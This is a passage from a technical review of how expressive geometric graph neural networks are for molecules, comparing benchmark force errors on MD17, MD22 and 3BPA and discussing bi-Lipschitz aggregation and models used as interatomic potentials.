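An incomplete network must make errors only on clouds it confuses with others and, if its output can't change too steeply, on clouds near them. The snapshots for one molecule in MD17 are small random distortions of a few shapes, so the network should confuse almost none of them. Even in QM9, which contains many symmetric molecules, Li and colleagues found that under 0.15% of molecules were close to the kind of symmetry that confusion requires. That is far too few to produce errors several times as large across a whole dataset.

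More expressive models also did not always have lower errors. DimeNet's force errors on revised MD17 were between 1.9 and 4.9 times those of 2-F-DisGNN, although both architectures can be complete. On ethanol, DimeNet's error was 2.4 times that of distance message passing. PaiNN separates all 17 test pairs that distance message passing confuses, yet its average rank was slightly worse.

The comparison with DimeNet is weakened because the completeness theorem doesn't cover the version in use, which has a cutoff and leaves out end points. 2-F-DisGNN and GeoNGNN make a better comparison, since both are complete for molecules of this size. Their errors are closer, but 2-F-DisGNN's force error was 44% higher than GeoNGNN's on uracil, and GeoNGNN's was 32% higher than 2-F-DisGNN's on toluene.

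An experiment on MD17 in the 2023 paper by Li and colleagues helps to explain why distance message passing does badly. It compares three networks that all store features for pairs and differ only in what the pair $(i,j)$ collects for each third point $w$:

- 2-DisGNN collects $h_{wj}$ and $h_{iw}$ in separate multisets. It is no more powerful than distance message passing.
- 2-e-DisGNN adds the missing side of the triangle, so it collects $(h_{wj},d_{iw})$ and $(h_{iw},d_{wj})$. With enough layers it is complete.
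- 2-E-DisGNN also adds the learned feature for that side, which gives it at least the power of 2-FWL.

| Force error, kcal/mol per Å | 2-DisGNN | 2-e-DisGNN | 2-E-DisGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin | 0.448 | 0.175 | 0.128 |
| Ethanol | 0.085 | 0.053 | 0.044 |
| Naphthalene | 0.132 | 0.041 | 0.053 |
| Uracil | 0.263 | 0.087 | 0.093 |

On average over all 16 targets, 2-E-DisGNN's errors were 39.8% lower than 2-DisGNN's but only 3.8% lower than 2-e-DisGNN's, so most of the gain comes from adding one distance.

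That distance also makes the network complete, but the gain more plausibly comes from each entry now containing all three sides of a triangle, which lets a single layer compute the angle at any corner. Distance message passing can recover angles too, but it needs several layers and has to extract them from sums over all neighbours. Energies depend strongly on the angles between bonds, so a network that computes angles directly should need fewer training examples.

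The same reasoning fits MACE and NequIP, which store features for single atoms and do about as well as the pair networks. Their products of equivariant tensors contain angles, in MACE from the first layer and in NequIP from the second. This reasoning doesn't explain why DimeNet, which also uses angles, does much worse.

### Larger molecules and higher temperatures

On the larger molecules of MD22, Li and colleagues found that GeoNGNN had an average rank of 2.93, behind MACE at 1.79 and about level with Equiformer, an equivariant transformer, at 3.00. Distance message passing had an average rank of 4.57, ahead of PaiNN, and its force errors were 1.4 to 4 times those of GeoNGNN. Enlarging GeoNGNN's marked copies usually reduced the errors but sometimes increased them, although larger copies can only add expressive power.

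The 3BPA dataset tests how well a model works outside its training data. Models learn from 500 snapshots of a drug-like molecule at 300 K and then predict forces at higher temperatures, where the molecule is more distorted.

| Force error, meV per Å | 300 K | 600 K | 1,200 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 8.8 | 21.8 | 62.0 |
| NequIP | 11.3 | 27.3 | 86.4 |
| GeoNGNN | 11.8 | 28.9 | 89.6 |

GeoNGNN is about level with NequIP, and MACE has clearly lower errors at every temperature. Li and colleagues suggest that equivariant features may generalise better than invariant ones, particularly on sparse graphs. MACE and NequIP both use equivariant features, so the gap between them shows that other design choices matter about as much.

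### Separating clouds by a usable margin

A completeness theorem guarantees different outputs for two different clouds, but the difference may be too small to use, for example because rounding removes it. Neural networks usually run in single precision, where neighbouring numbers close to 1 are about $10^{-7}$ apart. Hordan and colleagues found gaps as small as about $10^{-12}$ between a 2-FWL network's outputs for different graphs. If the outputs were close to 1, these gaps would disappear in single precision but remain in double precision, where the spacing is about $2\times10^{-16}$.

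The other limit is how steeply the last layers must vary with the features. If two molecules differ in energy by 1 meV and their features differ by $10^{-6}$, the last layers need a slope of 1,000 eV per unit to separate the energies. Rounding errors of $10^{-7}$ in the features then become errors of 0.1 meV in the energy. If the features differ by only $10^{-8}$, the rounding errors are larger than that difference.

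Sverdlov describes the property that rules out both problems. An invariant map $F$ is bi-Lipschitz if there are constants $0<c\leq C$ such that

$$c\,\rho(X,Y)\ \leq\ \|F(X)-F(Y)\|\ \leq\ C\,\rho(X,Y)$$

for all inputs $X$ and $Y$, where $\rho$ measures how different they are. The upper bound stops the network from amplifying small errors in the input. The lower bound ensures that different inputs get outputs that differ in proportion. Completeness requires only that the outputs differ at all.

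Smooth sums over neighbours can't satisfy the lower bound, because they change only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$ when the multiset $\{\!\{x,x\}\!\}$ becomes $\{\!\{x-\varepsilon,x+\varepsilon\}\!\}$. *FSW-GNN* (Sverdlov, Davidson, Dym and Amir, 2024) replaces the sum with an aggregation that projects the features onto a direction, sorts the resulting numbers and takes weighted averages of the sorted list, with weights that follow cosine waves.

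With the weight $\cos\pi t$, where $t$ runs from 0 at the start of the sorted list to 1 at the end, the averages of the two multisets differ by $2\varepsilon/\pi\approx0.64\,\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=0.001$, the difference is about 0.00064, while a typical smooth sum changes by about a millionth.

The resulting message-passing network is as powerful as 1-WL and bi-Lipschitz, provided that the node features stay in a bounded region. The proof uses the piecewise linearity of the output in the node features. A piecewise linear function such as $|x|$ grows in proportion to the distance from zero, while a smooth function such as $x^2$ is nearly flat near zero.

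The network also did well when a message had to travel far through a graph. On two families of test graphs, it was 100% accurate at every distance tested, up to 15 steps. Ordinary message-passing networks increasingly fail on such tasks as the distance grows.

The theorem covers message passing on ordinary graphs, not 2-FWL on point clouds. For point clouds, better aggregation wouldn't be enough to preserve the margin, because some of it is already lost when the points are reduced to distances. If the middle of three points on a line moves a small distance $\delta$ perpendicular to the line, the distances between the points change only in proportion to $\delta^2$.

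For energies, this loss is often harmless. In a straight molecule such as carbon dioxide, moving the carbon atom sideways by $\delta$ or by $-\delta$ gives mirror images with the same energy, so the energy also changes in proportion to $\delta^2$. The network doesn't need a steep slope to match it.

The loss matters more when the target doesn't shrink along with the features. In *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*, Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) found an example with MACE. They used it to predict a matrix, with components up to tensor order 6, that describes the electrons at each atom in slightly distorted gold crystals. They trained each model on one 64-atom structure and tested it on 99 others.

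MACE can produce a component either from features that go up to the component's order or by multiplying features of lower order. When it had to multiply, it fitted the component on the training structure, but its predictions on new structures were often no better than predicting zero. It generalized only for components within the order of its features.

Around an atom in a perfect gold crystal, the features of orders 1 to 3 are zero, as they are for a cube. In a slightly distorted crystal they are small but not zero, so in principle the network can build the higher-order features from them, but it has to amplify tiny numbers by factors that change steeply from one structure to the next.

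### Current practice

These networks are mainly used today as interatomic potentials, which replace quantum-mechanical calculations in simulations of molecules and materials. These potentials are trained on far larger datasets than MD17 and have to handle thousands of atoms, so they use a distance cutoff.

Many of them are equivariant networks in the style of NequIP and MACE that use single-atom features and tensor products. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) also cites AlphaNet, which works in local frames, and the graph atomic cluster expansion, which extends a method that describes an atom's surroundings with polynomials in its neighbours' positions.

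Other models have no built-in rotation symmetry. The best documented is the Point-Edge Transformer (PET), which learns the symmetry from randomly rotated training examples. Abbott and colleagues describe it as competitive with other potentials that cover many kinds of material. They also trained it on dipole moments, responses to electric fields, magnetic shielding and electron densities. It matched or improved on the published reference models, ran faster, and used less memory than the equivariant ones.

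A model like PET works with the vectors between atoms, so symmetry doesn't force it to give two different shapes the same output. However, it may make slightly different predictions for a molecule and a rotated copy. Abbott and colleagues found that larger versions of PET had smaller errors of this kind, and that the remaining errors had little effect on most of the quantities they calculated.

PET stores features for pairs of nearby atoms, as 2-FWL networks do, but pairs that start at the same atom exchange information by attention, a weighted average with learned weights. The pair $(i,j)$ therefore collects $h_{ik}$ from the other neighbours $k$ of atom $i$, without the $h_{kj}$ that 2-FWL would also use. The equivariant networks store no pair features, so they don't use the 2-FWL update either.

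With a cutoff, a 2-FWL update would be feasible for large systems. If each of 2,000 atoms has 30 neighbours, a layer would combine at most $2{,}000\times30\times30=1.8$ million pairs of features, compared with 8 billion without a cutoff. But the completeness theorem doesn't cover 2-FWL networks with a cutoff, and one that uses only distances below the cutoff lacks information that angles or vectors would provide.

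The benchmark results above may also be a poor guide to models at this scale. Abbott and colleagues note that built-in physical knowledge helps less as datasets and models grow, and can even become a disadvantage. The ranking on revised MD17 comes from training on only 950 snapshots, and a design that gives the network angles or triangles directly helps most when data is that limited.
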